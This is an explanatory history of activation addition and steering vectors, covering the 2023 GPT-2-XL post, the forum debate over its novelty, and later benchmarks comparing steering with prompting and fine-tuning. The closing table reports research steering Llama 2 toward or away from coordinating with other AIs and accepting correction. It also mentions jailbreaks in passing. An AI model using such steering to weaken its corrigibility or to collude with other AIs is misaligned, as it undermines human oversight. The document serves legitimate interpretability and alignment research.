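# How the Alignment Forum received activation addition and steering vectors in May and June 2023

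## What activation addition is and what came before it

Activation addition is a way of changing what a language model writes by adding a vector (a list of numbers) to the values the model computes partway through processing a text. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it needs no training. On 13 May 2023, Alex Turner and four colleagues described it on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical research on making AI systems do what people intend. They had tried it on GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that was weak by 2023 standards.

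Activations are the numbers a neural network computes at an intermediate layer while it processes an input. A steering vector is a vector added to those activations to change the model's behaviour. Turner's team coined the term "activation engineering" for all methods that steer a model by modifying its activations, including activation addition.

### How the method works

GPT-2-XL is a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts an end-of-text marker in front. The model looks up a vector of 1,600 numbers for each token. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. In each of the 48 layers, an attention step carries information only from earlier positions to later ones, and then a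 small feed-forward network processes each position separately. Both steps add their results to the stream. After the last layer, unembedding converts the stream at the final position into a probability for every token that could come next. One run from tokens to probabilities is called a forward pass. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Turner's team explained their intervention with a simplified example in which each residual stream holds one number instead of 1,600. The prompt "I love dogs" has four streams, counting the one for the end-of-text marker. The team first runs the model separately on the word " wedding" (with a leading space, because GPT-2's tokenizer attaches spaces to the words that follow them). Just before layer 6, the two streams from this run hold −10 at the marker and +36 at " wedding", and this pair of numbers is the steering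 vector. The team then runs "I love dogs" up to the same point, adds −10 to the stream at its marker and +36 to the stream at "I", and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The addition does not directly change the streams at "love" or "dogs", but attention in the later layers carries its effect forward, which changes the probabilities for the next token. This example uses a coefficient of +1, and a coefficient of +2 would make the additions −20 and +72.

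A single prompt often worked badly in practice. When the team added "Love" alone before layer 6, with a coefficient of +10, the completions were rather unloving. They had more success with two opposed prompts, and reported, as a matter of experience, that this also did less damage to the model. For "Love" and "Hate" the recipe is:

steering vector = activations for "Love" − activations for "Hate"

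new activations = old activations + 5 × steering vector

The team recorded both sets of activations just before layer 6 and added the vector there. The two prompts have identical activations at the end-of-text marker, because no later token can affect it, so the vector is zero at that position. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Hate" into "H" and "ate", so the team padded "Love" with a space to make the lengths match. On the prompt "I hate you because", the nonzero part of the vector is added to the streams of "I" and "hate". GPT-2-XL called the person a coward without the vector and wrote "you're a wonderful person" with it.

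The authors said in the post that they had selected these examples. For most demonstrations they generated three completions and printed the best. For the pair at the top of the post, in which the steered model writes "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever", they chose from thirty because they wanted a striking change of sentiment without profanity. The demonstrations are therefore good evidence that the method can produce such text, but they don't reliably show how often it does.

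Some of the other demonstrations went beyond mood. The team subtracted "The Eiffel Tower is in France" from "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and added the result before layer 24 with a coefficient of +10. The model then wrote that the tower's visitors went to the Vatican. Slight rewordings of that pair worked much less well, and the team could not explain why. The team also reported searching for an hour without finding a vector that made the model speak French. A vector meant to plant a conditional rule (say a certain phrase after every "goose") produced gibberish. Large coefficients had inconsistent effects. A wedding vector at +100 wrecked the text, while an "Anger" minus "Calm" vector at +2,000 left it readable.

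The effect also depends on where in the prompt the vector is added. The team sampled 100 completions of "I went up to my friend and said" with a wedding vector at the front, in the middle or at the end of the prompt, and counted wedding words. The averages were 0.70, 0.81 and 0.87 per completion, respectively, but adding the vector at the end broke the grammar. The last stream of the prompt produces the first new token, and with the vector added there, the model's most likely continuations of "said" included "party" and "dress". The team guessed that the model had no time to recover from the change, and they normally added vectors at the front.

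### The perplexity test

A vector that makes a model talk about weddings is of little interest if it ruins the model's other abilities. The post's main test for this used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gives to each token, so a model that gave every token in the text a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. If steering damages the model, perplexity on sensible text should rise.

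The team had GPT-4 write a summary of recent trends in the wedding industry and another on the shipping industry, and split both into sentences. They ran each sentence through GPT-2-XL with and without a steering vector made from " weddings" minus a space, with a coefficient of +1, and repeated this for each of the 48 layers where the vector could be added. They scored each sentence separately because the few directly modified positions would hardly affect the score for a whole essay, making the method look better than it was. They left the first two positions out of the score because the vector scrambles the prediction at the position where it is added, as the "said party" example shows, and in ordinary use nobody samples from that prediction.

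Adding the vector at any layer except the first lowered perplexity on the wedding sentences. Before about layer 9, it also markedly raised perplexity on the shipping sentences, which the authors took to mean that early additions break the model a little and make it spam wedding words. At layers 10 to 17, it made the wedding sentences more predictable without making the shipping sentences less predictable. The perplexity curves for a Wikipedia description of Macedonia and a recipe for vegan banana bread had the same shape as the curve for the shipping sentences.

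The results for a single prompt fit this. After "I'm excited because I'm going to a", the vector made " wedding" the most probable next token. It contributed over thirty times as much to the total change in the probabilities as the next-largest contributor, " br", which is GPT-2's first token for "bridal".

The result is solid but covers only one topic vector, at moderate strength, in the middle layers. At layer 16, coefficients above +3 began to do harm, and the authors conceded that some of their more striking demonstrations, which used larger coefficients, probably degraded the model. In a second test, they built a " worst" vector and measured perplexity on 300 Yelp reviews of a Las Vegas buffet, split equally among negative, neutral and positive. The vector favoured the negative reviews, as intended, but at most layers it also made the neutral and positive ones more predictable. Perplexity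 on a few pages of prose is also weak evidence of whether a steered model keeps its factual knowledge or its ability to follow an argument, neither of which the post tested.

### Where the idea came from

Arithmetic on word vectors predates activation addition by ten years. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) trained small networks that give each word a vector. They built on an earlier finding that the vector for "King", minus "Man", plus "Woman", lies closest to "Queen", and wrote nearly 20,000 questions of this kind, such as which word stands to "small" as "biggest" stands to "big". The arithmetic often worked but was not reliable. In a comparison of architectures of equal size, their skip-gram model got 55% of the questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar exactly right.

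Image models offered a closer precedent. Some image generators turn a point in a "latent space" into a picture. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, computed a "smile vector" by averaging the latent vectors of smiling faces and subtracting the average for faces without a smile. Adding the vector made a face smile, and subtracting it removed the smile. Women in the photo collection smiled more often than men, so the first version of the vector also made faces more masculine when it removed their smiles. White fixed this by balancing the data. Any vector made by subtraction can have this problem, because it contains everything that differs between the two sides, not just the intended difference. White averaged over thousands of labelled faces, whereas "Love" minus "Hate" uses only one pair of words.

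Subramani, Suresh and Peters introduced steering vectors for language models, under that name, a year before the post, in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022). They worked with the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, and kept its weights frozen. They chose a target sentence, started from a random vector, and used gradient descent, the step-by-step error reduction that also trains networks, to adjust the vector until adding it to the model's activations made the model produce the sentence. This worked almost perfectly in the middle layers but failed at the very first and last stages of the network. They then found vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant reviews and added the difference between the two averages to the vector for a new sentence. At sufficient strength, this changed "the taste is excellent!" to "the taste is unpleasant."

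A month before the post, Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023) published *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, which showed how to change what a model outputs about a particular person or thing. Working with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they trained a function that turns the model's activations for a phrase such as "plays the oboe" into an edit to its activations for a name. In one experiment, they gave GPT-J a sentence from someone's biography and had it rank 28 occupations. It ranked the correct occupation first 55% of the time without the edit and 71% with it. When the prompt included no biography, the edit raised accuracy from 5% to 66%.

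Both methods find their vectors, or the function that makes them, by optimisation. Turner's team made a narrow claim to novelty, that they were the first to steer a language model by adding activation vectors they had not optimised. Without optimisation, a new vector is very quick to try, and the team spent only minutes on each. A success also means something different, because an optimiser can search the whole space for a vector that forces the desired output, whereas plain subtraction works only if the model's own activations already differ in a usable way. Readers soon disputed how much the method differed from earlier work, particularly from methods that edit weights.

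Turner's team came to the idea by studying a network that solved mazes. Other researchers had used reinforcement learning to train this small network (about 3.5 million parameters) to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese that was always somewhere near the top-right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right. In work posted in March 2023, Turner's team ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, and called the difference in activations about halfway through the network a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the mouse mostly ignore the cheese. Over 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner split fell from 0.81 to 0.03.

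Adding the cheese vector, however, had almost no effect, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was in about the same place. This suggests that subtracting the vector hid the cheese from the network more than it weakened a general attraction to cheese. But the steered mouse did not always behave as it did in a maze without cheese.

A colleague objected that a good technique should produce more than one such vector. Turner gave himself a day to find another, and his first attempt worked. He subtracted the activations for a normal maze from those for a version with a path reaching further into the top-right corner. The resulting "top-right vector" drew the mouse to that corner, worked in other mazes, and could be combined with the cheese vector to produce both effects at once. Adding it worked but subtracting it did little, the reverse of the cheese vector. Too large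 a coefficient made the mouse's choices random. Turner said he did not know why any of this worked, but by 9 March he gave a 65% chance that the same trick could quickly change what drives a language model's decisions. The work on GPT-2-XL tested that prediction.

### The Forum, LessWrong and the first reception

The Alignment Forum shares accounts and content with LessWrong, a larger discussion site about reasoning and AI. Every post and comment that members make on the Forum also appears on LessWrong. Anyone with a LessWrong account can comment there, and Forum members can promote selected comments to the Forum. Co-author Lisa Thiergart's LessWrong profile (lisathiergart) lists the steering post with 98 comments, while the Forum's copy shows 63. The reactions therefore come from a mixed but self-selected group of alignment researchers, machine-learning academics and interested amateurs,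 most of whom already took the risks of advanced AI seriously.

That audience liked the post, which has a score of 439 on the same profile, more than four times that of the top-right-vector post. Thomas Kwa called it the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment to date, though in an edit on 25 May he ranked reinforcement learning from human feedback ahead of it. Other readers built their own vectors or asked for a fuller comparison with the academic literature. LessWrong's moderators also curated the post, which is how they recommend a piece to the whole site. The curator was more reserved than the score might suggest, calling the idea "both interesting and promising" but admitting a lot of uncertainty about how useful it would be, and asked for more work in the area.

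## May 2023: comparisons with prompting, fine-tuning and weight editing

The two standard ways to change what a language model writes were to put instructions or examples in its prompt and to fine-tune it, which means training it further so that its weights change. Turner's team argued in the post that activation addition had advantages over both.

Their case against prompts was mostly practical. A prompt uses up part of the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once, and a steering vector doesn't. A user can also turn the wedding talk up a little at a time, because a steering vector's coefficient can take any value, while a prompt either contains a word or doesn't. In a 2024 revision of *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, the paper that grew out of the post, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) called the saved space a small benefit now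 that some context windows hold millions of tokens.

The paper also argues, more ambitiously, that steering might produce behaviour that no prompt can. A model that learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians may have the mechanisms for both eloquence and mathematics. But if nothing in its training data combined the two, it would correctly treat eloquent mathematical prose as improbable, whatever the prompt. Adding vectors might activate both mechanisms at once. This remains a thought experiment, because none of the paper's benchmarks tests a combination missing from the training data.

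"Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector" argued that activation addition is faster than fine-tuning and takes less computation. Fine-tuning needs backward passes, which compute how each weight should change, usually over many examples. Activation addition needs one forward pass on each of two short prompts, plus some trial and error to choose the layer and coefficient. It leaves the weights unchanged, so removing the vector restores the original model exactly. The post also speculated that steering could reach properties inside a model that fine-tuning can't.

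### The test against a prepended token

The authors tested whether adding the wedding vector, which comes from the word " weddings", does more than put that word in the prompt. They compared the vector with the token " weddings" placed in front of the text. For each, they divided GPT-2-XL's perplexity with the intervention by its perplexity without it, so a ratio below 1 means that the model predicted the text better with the intervention.

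| Text | Steering vector | Prepended token |
|---|---|---|
| About weddings | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Unrelated | 0.994 | 1.132 |

The token and the vector helped about equally on wedding text, but the token raised perplexity on unrelated text by 13% while the vector left it almost unchanged, so the two interventions are not equivalent.

This comparison doesn't show that steering beats a well-written prompt. Putting " weddings" in front of a sentence about something else makes strange text, and a model that predicts text well should assign a lower probability to the rest of the sentence. Someone who wanted a model to mention weddings would write an instruction, or an opening sentence that led naturally to the subject. Perplexity also doesn't measure the quality of what the model writes. And GPT-2-XL is a poor model for testing prompting, because OpenAI never trained it to follow instructions.

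### Task arithmetic and the argument over novelty

The sharpest criticism concerned a method that edits weights. In December 2022, Gabriel Ilharco, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues had published *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Their recipe is:

task vector = weights after fine-tuning − weights before fine-tuning

new weights = original weights + coefficient × task vector

A positive coefficient adds what the model learned in fine-tuning, and a negative one removes it. For example, one can make a model less toxic by fine-tuning a copy on toxic text and subtracting the resulting task vector from the original. One can also add together task vectors for different skills. Task vectors resemble "Love" minus "Hate", except that they are differences between weights rather than activations.

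Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, commented that posts like this should cover related work more thoroughly, since empirical papers usually discuss ten or more earlier works. He had looked for task arithmetic and found one sentence about it in a footnote. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that he had counted about ten works in the related work section and that a footnote was a fine place for one of them. Another commenter worked out that Hendrycks had mistaken a formatting break for the end of the section. Hendrycks agreed, but pointed out that the works after the break were much older.

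Hendrycks's underlying question still applied despite the misreading. He quoted Thomas Kwa's praise for the post and asked whether academics with no particular concern about catastrophic risk had already published a similar idea. If they had, he thought, it reflected badly on the community's ability to notice progress made elsewhere.

One commenter answered that a task vector requires many backward passes over a lot of data, whereas a steering vector requires very little of either, making it orders of magnitude more efficient. Hendrycks accepted this and asked whether the more efficient method performed worse. Nobody in the exchange could answer, because nobody had compared the two methods directly. In a further reply, a commenter agreed that a peer reviewer could reasonably request such a comparison, for instance on reducing toxicity.

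Turner moved the related work out of the footnotes and added a paragraph that described task arithmetic as a "dual" version of activation addition. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley who posts as jsteinhardt, wrote that the paragraph hadn't helped him tell whether the post was basically the same as the task arithmetic paper, and that he was assuming it was for the time being. He also complained that a moderator was nitpicking Hendrycks instead of engaging with his point, and that other experts had stopped raising such points because of responses like that.

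Turner replied that the work was very different. He proposed stating more plainly that activation addition modifies forward passes and leaves the weights unchanged. He said that the section cited 14 papers, that he had since removed the confusing break, and that correcting Hendrycks's mistake was not a nitpick. He then added subheadings to the section.

Steinhardt's second comment was warmer and more substantial. He called the write-up more thorough than nearly everything else on LessWrong, and thought Hendrycks had focused too much on one paper. In his view, the closest precedents were in computer vision, where researchers had long worked with activation vectors. He regarded the whole field as variations on a single idea, which is to find a direction and apply it to a model's weights or activations. The direction can be found by training or by averaging, he said, and averaging is "more or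 less the same as one step of gradient descent". He added that what works for weights usually works for activations, and vice versa. He concluded that the authors had adapted well-explored ideas to a use that interested them, and that calling activation additions "a new way of interacting with LLMs" could mislead readers. Turner thanked him and said the comment would probably improve the post and the coming paper.

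Elsewhere in the comments, one of the authors was less certain about the method's value than the post's admirers were. The author thought activation additions would have extreme advantages over task vectors if they could switch a model's priorities on and off, but that task vectors were probably more important if activation additions only made superficial changes to style. The author did not yet know which was true.

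### How far the methods are interchangeable

Steinhardt gave no derivation for his remark about averaging, but it is exact in one simple case. Suppose someone trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off a model's activations, to tell loving texts from hateful ones. The probe multiplies each activation vector h by a vector of weights w and adds up the products to get a score. If w starts at zero, the loss is the usual logistic one, and there are equally many texts of each kind, the first step of gradient descent gives

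w = (η/4) × (mean h for loving texts − mean h for hateful texts)

where η is the step size. Apart from its length, this is the vector that plain subtraction of averages produces. The resemblance is looser for vectors trained on a model's output, such as those of Subramani, Suresh and Peters. There the gradient depends on what every later layer does with the activations, and subtraction ignores the later layers entirely.

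Some activation edits are also exactly equivalent to weight edits. Adding one fixed vector at every position is the same as changing a bias, a constant that a layer adds to its output, and biases are among a model's weights. Activation addition changes only a few positions, so it is not quite equivalent to a bias change. A task vector can do more than change a bias, because if fine-tuning changes a weight matrix by ΔW, the matrix's output shifts by ΔW times its input, and that shift varies with the input.

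Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, worked out how to convert a fine-tuned weight change into an ordinary steering vector. They scale the weight change by a strength s, calculate how fast the activations at a given layer start to move as s rises from zero, and average the result over many inputs to get the vector. The approximation is less accurate when the shift varies a lot between inputs, and the bound on the error from treating the change as linear grows with the square of s. The resulting vectors controlled behaviour more accurately than those from existing steering methods.

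This supports Steinhardt's view for small changes. In practice, though, steering vectors for several behaviours often combine badly, while task vectors and similar weight changes combine well. Kunda and colleagues developed the method to give steering the same advantage.

### The first benchmarks

The paper that followed the post tested activation addition on toxicity, the example raised in the comments. It left out task arithmetic and all other fine-tuning baselines to limit the comparison to lighter methods. The paper also has a table of earlier work, sorted by whether each method alters weights or activations. This gives the context Steinhardt requested but does not answer Hendrycks's question about performance.

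Turner and colleagues tested toxicity by having OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model from Meta, continue 1,000 prompts chosen because they tend to draw out toxic text. Software scored the toxicity of each continuation. The average score was 0.134 without steering, 0.112 with steering, and 0.122 with the best competing method, which adjusts token probabilities during generation. With the newer Llama 3, steering lowered the score only from 0.114 to 0.108.

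The prompting baseline was weak. Its toxicity score of 0.200 was worse than that of the unmodified model. That figure also came from an earlier paper that used different sampling settings. The activation addition experiments restricted the model to its most likely tokens, which tends to produce smoother text, so the large advantage in fluency over prompting (13.8 against 54.3, where lower is better) isn't a like-for-like comparison.

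The sentiment task was to continue a film review with the opposite sentiment. Steering turned negative reviews positive 56% of the time with OPT and 67% with Llama 3, compared with 45% and 42% without steering. The paper claimed the best result to date for turning negative reviews positive, but only the Llama 3 result supported this. With OPT, a rival method reached 62%, though its text was much less fluent. When turning positive reviews negative with OPT, steering succeeded 43% of the time and the same rival method 63%.

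The paper filled one gap in the original post by showing that the wedding vector had a negligible effect on GPT-2-XL's ability to complete nearly 30,000 factual sentences. The authors also conceded that fine-tuning is more flexible, and they doubted that steering could teach a model a new skill.

Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher who was sceptical of the method, later accepted that steering sometimes gets more out of a handful of examples than ordinary fine-tuning does. He thought it could also beat a quick prompt with a few examples, particularly when the examples don't make the desired trait obvious, but he was unsure how it compared with a carefully written prompt. He would be surprised if a steering vector added anything to a model already trained on plenty of good demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning. He also dismissed the saving in context space, because one can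 train a model to behave as if a given prompt were always present. More generally, he complained that advocates rarely specified which problem they were solving or which baseline they claimed to beat.

### AxBench and the Gemini experiments

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, made the kind of comparison that the early work lacked. They took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tried to make two of Google's instruction-following models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, work each concept into answers to ordinary requests. A language model graded every answer 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the request, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any of them is zero. For each concept, the team chose the steering strength that scored best on five requests and measured the score on five others. Another language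 model wrote the prompts.

| Method | What it changes | Mean score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Activations, through a trained edit | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights (2B model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | A small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, through a trained vector | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Activations, through an untrained vector | 0.239 |

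The test did not include activation addition. The most similar method it included was difference in means, which subtracts the average activations of texts without a concept from the average for texts with it. This used 144 examples per concept, where Turner's team used two prompts. Its low score is therefore strong evidence that untrained vectors can't generally replace prompts, though the concepts came from automatically generated labels that tend to describe particular words rather than broad traits. With the larger model, scores for prompting rose from about 0.7 to 1.07, while those for difference in means barely changed.

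LoReFT complicates the contrast between steering and fine-tuning because it edits activations, yet Wu and colleagues class it as fine-tuning. On this benchmark, whether an intervention was trained mattered more than whether it acted on weights or activations, which is roughly what Steinhardt's argument implies.

Turner met the same obstacle on a much stronger model when he and Mark Kurzeja tried to steer Gemini 1.5 towards truthful answers at Google DeepMind. Early evidence suggested that untrained vectors, which had done well on Gemini 1.0, did not work as well on Gemini 1.5, so the team trained them with a method called BiDPO. It adjusts a vector so that adding it makes the right answer more likely and subtracting it makes the right answer less likely. They used 256 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the vector raised accuracy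 by 16 percentage points, compared with 4 points from putting the same 256 questions and answers in the prompt.

Then Google updated the model. The vector still raised accuracy from 75% to 92.6%, but the 256-example prompt now reached 95%, and LoRA did at least as well. An internal client who had strongly preferred the steered model now strongly preferred the prompted one. The team also found that an apparent improvement on a second test had come from a labelling error that swapped right and wrong answers. The project ended after these findings. In their 2025 account, Turner and Kurzeja called the result largely negative, and Turner wrote that Greenblatt, who had been sceptical, had predicted it better than he had. The vector's earlier advantage had depended on a model that learned unusually little from examples in its prompt, a weakness that GPT-2-XL shares.

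### Where steering competes in 2026

Newer results are more favourable to steering on some tasks. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues) introduced a training method called RePS and described it as competitive with prompting. RePS also resisted jailbreaks (inputs written to defeat a model's instructions) that overcame prompting. *Shifting Perspectives* (Siddique, Khalid and colleagues) found that individually tuned steering vectors reduced social bias more than prompting did in every case tested. The average improvement was 12.8% on the question set used for tuning, 8.3% on a second test, CLEAR-Bias, and 1% on a third, StereoSet.

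Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested goals at three levels of detail in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, and their results explain part of this mixed picture. The broadest goal might be to express autonomy, the next to express it through self-directed choice, and the most specific to do so using the word "self-authored". They scored the answers from 0 to 4, again with a harmonic mean that included relevance and fluency. On Gemma-2-9B, difference in means averaged 2.76 on the broadest goals and RePS 2.94, close to prompting's score of about 3. On the most specific goals, prompting stayed near 3, but RePS dropped to 1.72 and difference in means to 0.07. Overall, prompting had the highest average on all three models tested. Steering thus does best at broad shifts of mood and attitude, which made up many of the 2023 demonstrations.

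The remaining gap may come from adding the same vector with the same strength at every token. A prompt stays in the context and can still guide the model late in a long answer, as *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) points out. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured what a prompt does to a model's activations by running the same answer with and without it. The prompt shifted the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. They trained a steering method to imitate those shifts by choosing its strength separately for each token. It outperformed existing steering methods and compared favourably with prompting on AxBench. But it was trained on answers the model had written under a prompt, so somebody still had to find a prompt that worked.

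## May and June 2023: readers' experiments and the evidence for linear representations

Turner's team thought activation addition also gave evidence about how GPT-2-XL represents concepts. If adding "Love" minus "Hate" makes the model write more lovingly, the model may encode love as a direction in its activation space, an idea researchers call linear representation.

The post quotes an argument from Aryan Bhatt that splits the model in two just before layer 6. Let f be the first part, which turns a prompt into activations, and g the second part, which turns activations into next-token probabilities. An ordinary run on a prompt x computes g(f(x)). Leaving out the coefficient, activation addition computes

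g(f(Love) − f(Hate) + f(x))

During training, g only received activations that f had produced from a text. Probably no text would make f produce the sum above, so g could easily have returned nonsense. Yet the model wrote readable text that combined the meaning of x with that of the added prompts. This combination impressed Bhatt more than the linearity did, and it would have surprised him even if the operation had not been addition.

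### Why steering might be better evidence than a probe

Earlier evidence for linear representation came largely from probes. A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain some piece of information, but the model's later layers may never use it. Steering tests directly whether the model uses the information, because researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) treats the claim that activations contain information as separate from the claim that the model uses it, and says researchers often conflate the two.

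A probe also tests a weaker kind of linearity. It only needs a flat boundary between loving and hateful texts, and the shift from a hateful sentence to its loving counterpart could differ from sentence to sentence. A steering vector that works everywhere needs that shift to be roughly the same each time. Probes have found such boundaries in many modern models, but *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a boundary doesn't guarantee a consistent direction for manipulating a concept.

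The team ran controls for two uninteresting reasons steering might work. The first was that any large change to the activations might alter the text. To test this, they added random vectors with the same length as an "Anger" minus "Calm" vector scaled by +10. The completions shifted noticeably (Shrek became "she") but stayed about as coherent as unsteered text. The second was that the vector might act like an extra word in the prompt. To test this, they took the difference between the embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm", which are the vectors the model looks up before any layer runs, and added it at layer 20. This had much less effect than adding the difference between activations recorded at layer 20, so the processing in the earlier layers mattered.

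The authors cautioned that GPT-2-XL might not have a "wedding" feature, and that their vector could be a mixture of several features that together make wedding talk likely. The controls support the claim that some directions carry meaning the model uses, but they don't show that each human concept has its own direction.

### French, and what large coefficients do

Readers soon tested the method on other models and other goals. One commenter got it running on Llama-7B, where the "Love" minus "Hate" vector worked but a vector for Rome and Paris did not.

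The team had failed to make GPT-2-XL speak French by adding "Je m'appelle" minus "My name is" before layer 6, with a coefficient of +5. Commenters suggested using ten or twenty pairs of phrases, or a thousand pairs of words. One commenter got French out of the model with what they called "an even dumber approach". They cut sentences and their translations into fragments, made hybrids that began in English and switched to French at every possible point, and combined 56 additions based on them. Turner worried that so many additions overwrote the residual stream. If so, the model would lose the original prompt's content at those positions, and the result would be weak evidence about whether "in French" can be added to that content.

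Another comment explained how a vector can overwrite the stream without wrecking the text. Before each attention or feed-forward step, GPT-2 applies LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the stream's 1,600 numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling every number therefore makes no difference to what the step receives. For a stream h and a steering vector v with a very large coefficient c,

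LayerNorm(h + c·v) ≈ LayerNorm(v)

Suppose h and v have equal length and are at right angles. With a coefficient of 5, the sum points within about 11 degrees of v, and with a coefficient of 100, within about 0.6 degrees. Raising the coefficient to 2,000 changes almost nothing. Later layers add very little to the stream by comparison, so v determines the prediction at that position. Attention also reads the normalised stream, so other positions receive a signal of ordinary size. The completion can stay readable as long as those positions don't depend on whatever the vector replaced.

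This accounts for the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector that left the text readable at +2,000, but not for the wedding vector that ruined it at +100. One reader suggested that the prompts caused the problem. The team had subtracted "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from "I talk about weddings constantly", and a person who says either sentence probably has weddings on their mind. The two sets of activations would then be very similar, and their difference might be unnatural. LayerNorm makes this more plausible, because with a large coefficient the later layers receive little except that difference.

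LayerNorm also weakens some of the evidence for linearity. When c is very large, f(x) makes up almost none of Bhatt's sum at the modified positions, so the operation is closer to replacing activations than to adding concepts. The wedding test, with a coefficient of +1, is better evidence than the demonstrations with very large coefficients.

### Did the method need opposites?

The team had reported that paired prompts worked better than single ones. A commenter asked for evidence and ran a blind test comparing completions made with 5 × "Love" against completions made with 5 × ("Love" − "Hate"). The commenter judged "Love" alone more loving 15 times and the pair more loving 12 times, and judged each more coherent 13 times. Turner replied that the team's preference came from early trials with other prompts and that he had no experiment to cite.

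One person's 27 verdicts can't settle the matter, since they are compatible with "Love" alone winning anywhere from about 37% to 73% of such comparisons. The team's failure with "Love" alone used a coefficient of +10, so the strength may have been the problem. In principle, subtracting "Hate" helps by cancelling whatever the activations for the two words share, such as being a single word at the start of a text. The blind test suggests that this shared part did little harm at moderate strength.

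### The truncated wedding vector

In another experiment, the team added only the first part of a wedding vector, setting the rest of its 1,600 numbers to zero. The effect grew gradually as they kept more of the numbers. The team didn't know how to interpret this, and a commenter who works with high-dimensional geometry offered an explanation.

In a space with many dimensions, two random vectors are nearly always close to perpendicular. The commenter estimated that in 1,600 dimensions the angle between them is 82 to 98 degrees 99% of the time, though the true range is narrower, about 86 to 94 degrees. A model can therefore store many concepts in nearly perpendicular directions and combine them with little interference. A truncated wedding vector remains far closer to the full wedding vector than to the vector for any unrelated concept.

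The commenter put the angle at 60 degrees for a vector with half its numbers set to zero, and gave a 20% chance that the figures were wrong. It should be 45. Let w be the full vector and w′ the truncated one. The numbers that survive are the same in both, so the dot product of w and w′ is the squared length of w′, and

cos(angle) = |w′|² / (|w| × |w′|) = |w′| / |w|

If the squared length of the wedding vector w is spread evenly over its coordinates, keeping a fraction p of them gives a vector w′ whose cosine with w is about √p. Keeping half gives a cosine of 0.71, or an angle of 45 degrees, and keeping 70% gives 0.84, or 33 degrees. Adding w′ is equivalent to adding w at strength p, plus a perpendicular component √(p(1 − p)) times as long as w. With 70% of the coordinates, the intervention adds 0.7 of w and a perpendicular component about 0.46 times as long as w.

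This explains a graded effect, but not why, on one prompt, keeping 70% of the dimensions produced more wedding talk than keeping all of them. Another reader suggested that the full vector pushed the activations so far from their normal range that the model produced fewer wedding words. That is a reasonable guess, since truncation also lowers the vector's effective strength. The reader proposed checking it by varying the fraction of dimensions and the coefficient together.

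### Scoring and averaging vectors

In June, *Experiments in Evaluating Steering Vectors* replaced choosing vectors by hand with an automatic search. ChatGPT wrote candidate prompt pairs for making GPT-2-XL talk about weddings. The score was the probability GPT-3 gave to "Yes" when asked whether a completion mentioned weddings.

The candidates varied a lot, in ways the author couldn't predict. One of the best was "Wedding Planning Adventures" minus "Adventures in self-discovery". Subtraction works position by position, so this pair subtracts the activations at "Ad" from those at "W", which looks meaningless. A commenter replied that attention has already moved information between positions by the layer where the subtraction happens, so the method isn't subtracting words. The gist of the whole phrase may be at one of the last positions.

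Success also depended on the prompt. The third-best vector did very well on the first test prompt and poorly on the last. The author added the three best vectors together, each at a third of its strength, and the result scored higher than any of the three. Linear representation predicts this improvement, because if each vector is a shared wedding direction plus its own unrelated error, averaging n vectors keeps the direction and shrinks the error by a factor of about √n.

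The score had a weakness, however, since a model that ignored the prompt and wrote effusively about weddings would get a perfect score. The combined vector came close to producing this behavior. Given a line about science as the antidote to superstition, the model continued, "It's a joyous time of year for me". A commenter called such completions monomaniacal and suggested a lower coefficient. The author agreed that the next step was to work out what a person would want to read.

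A commenter on the May post had proposed averaging over many prompt pairs and adding the result at every position. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, including Turner, later developed nearly the same design in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). They took hundreds of two-option questions about a behaviour and appended either the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour or the letter of the other answer. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations at those two letters. During generation, they added it at every position after the user's prompt, while the commenter had proposed adding it to the prompt as well.

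They said they departed from activation addition because it didn't work consistently across behaviours and was sensitive to wording. The table shows their results for Llama 2 13B Chat as the average probability of the answer that exhibits the behaviour, over 50 new questions per behaviour.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
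| Accepting correction | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
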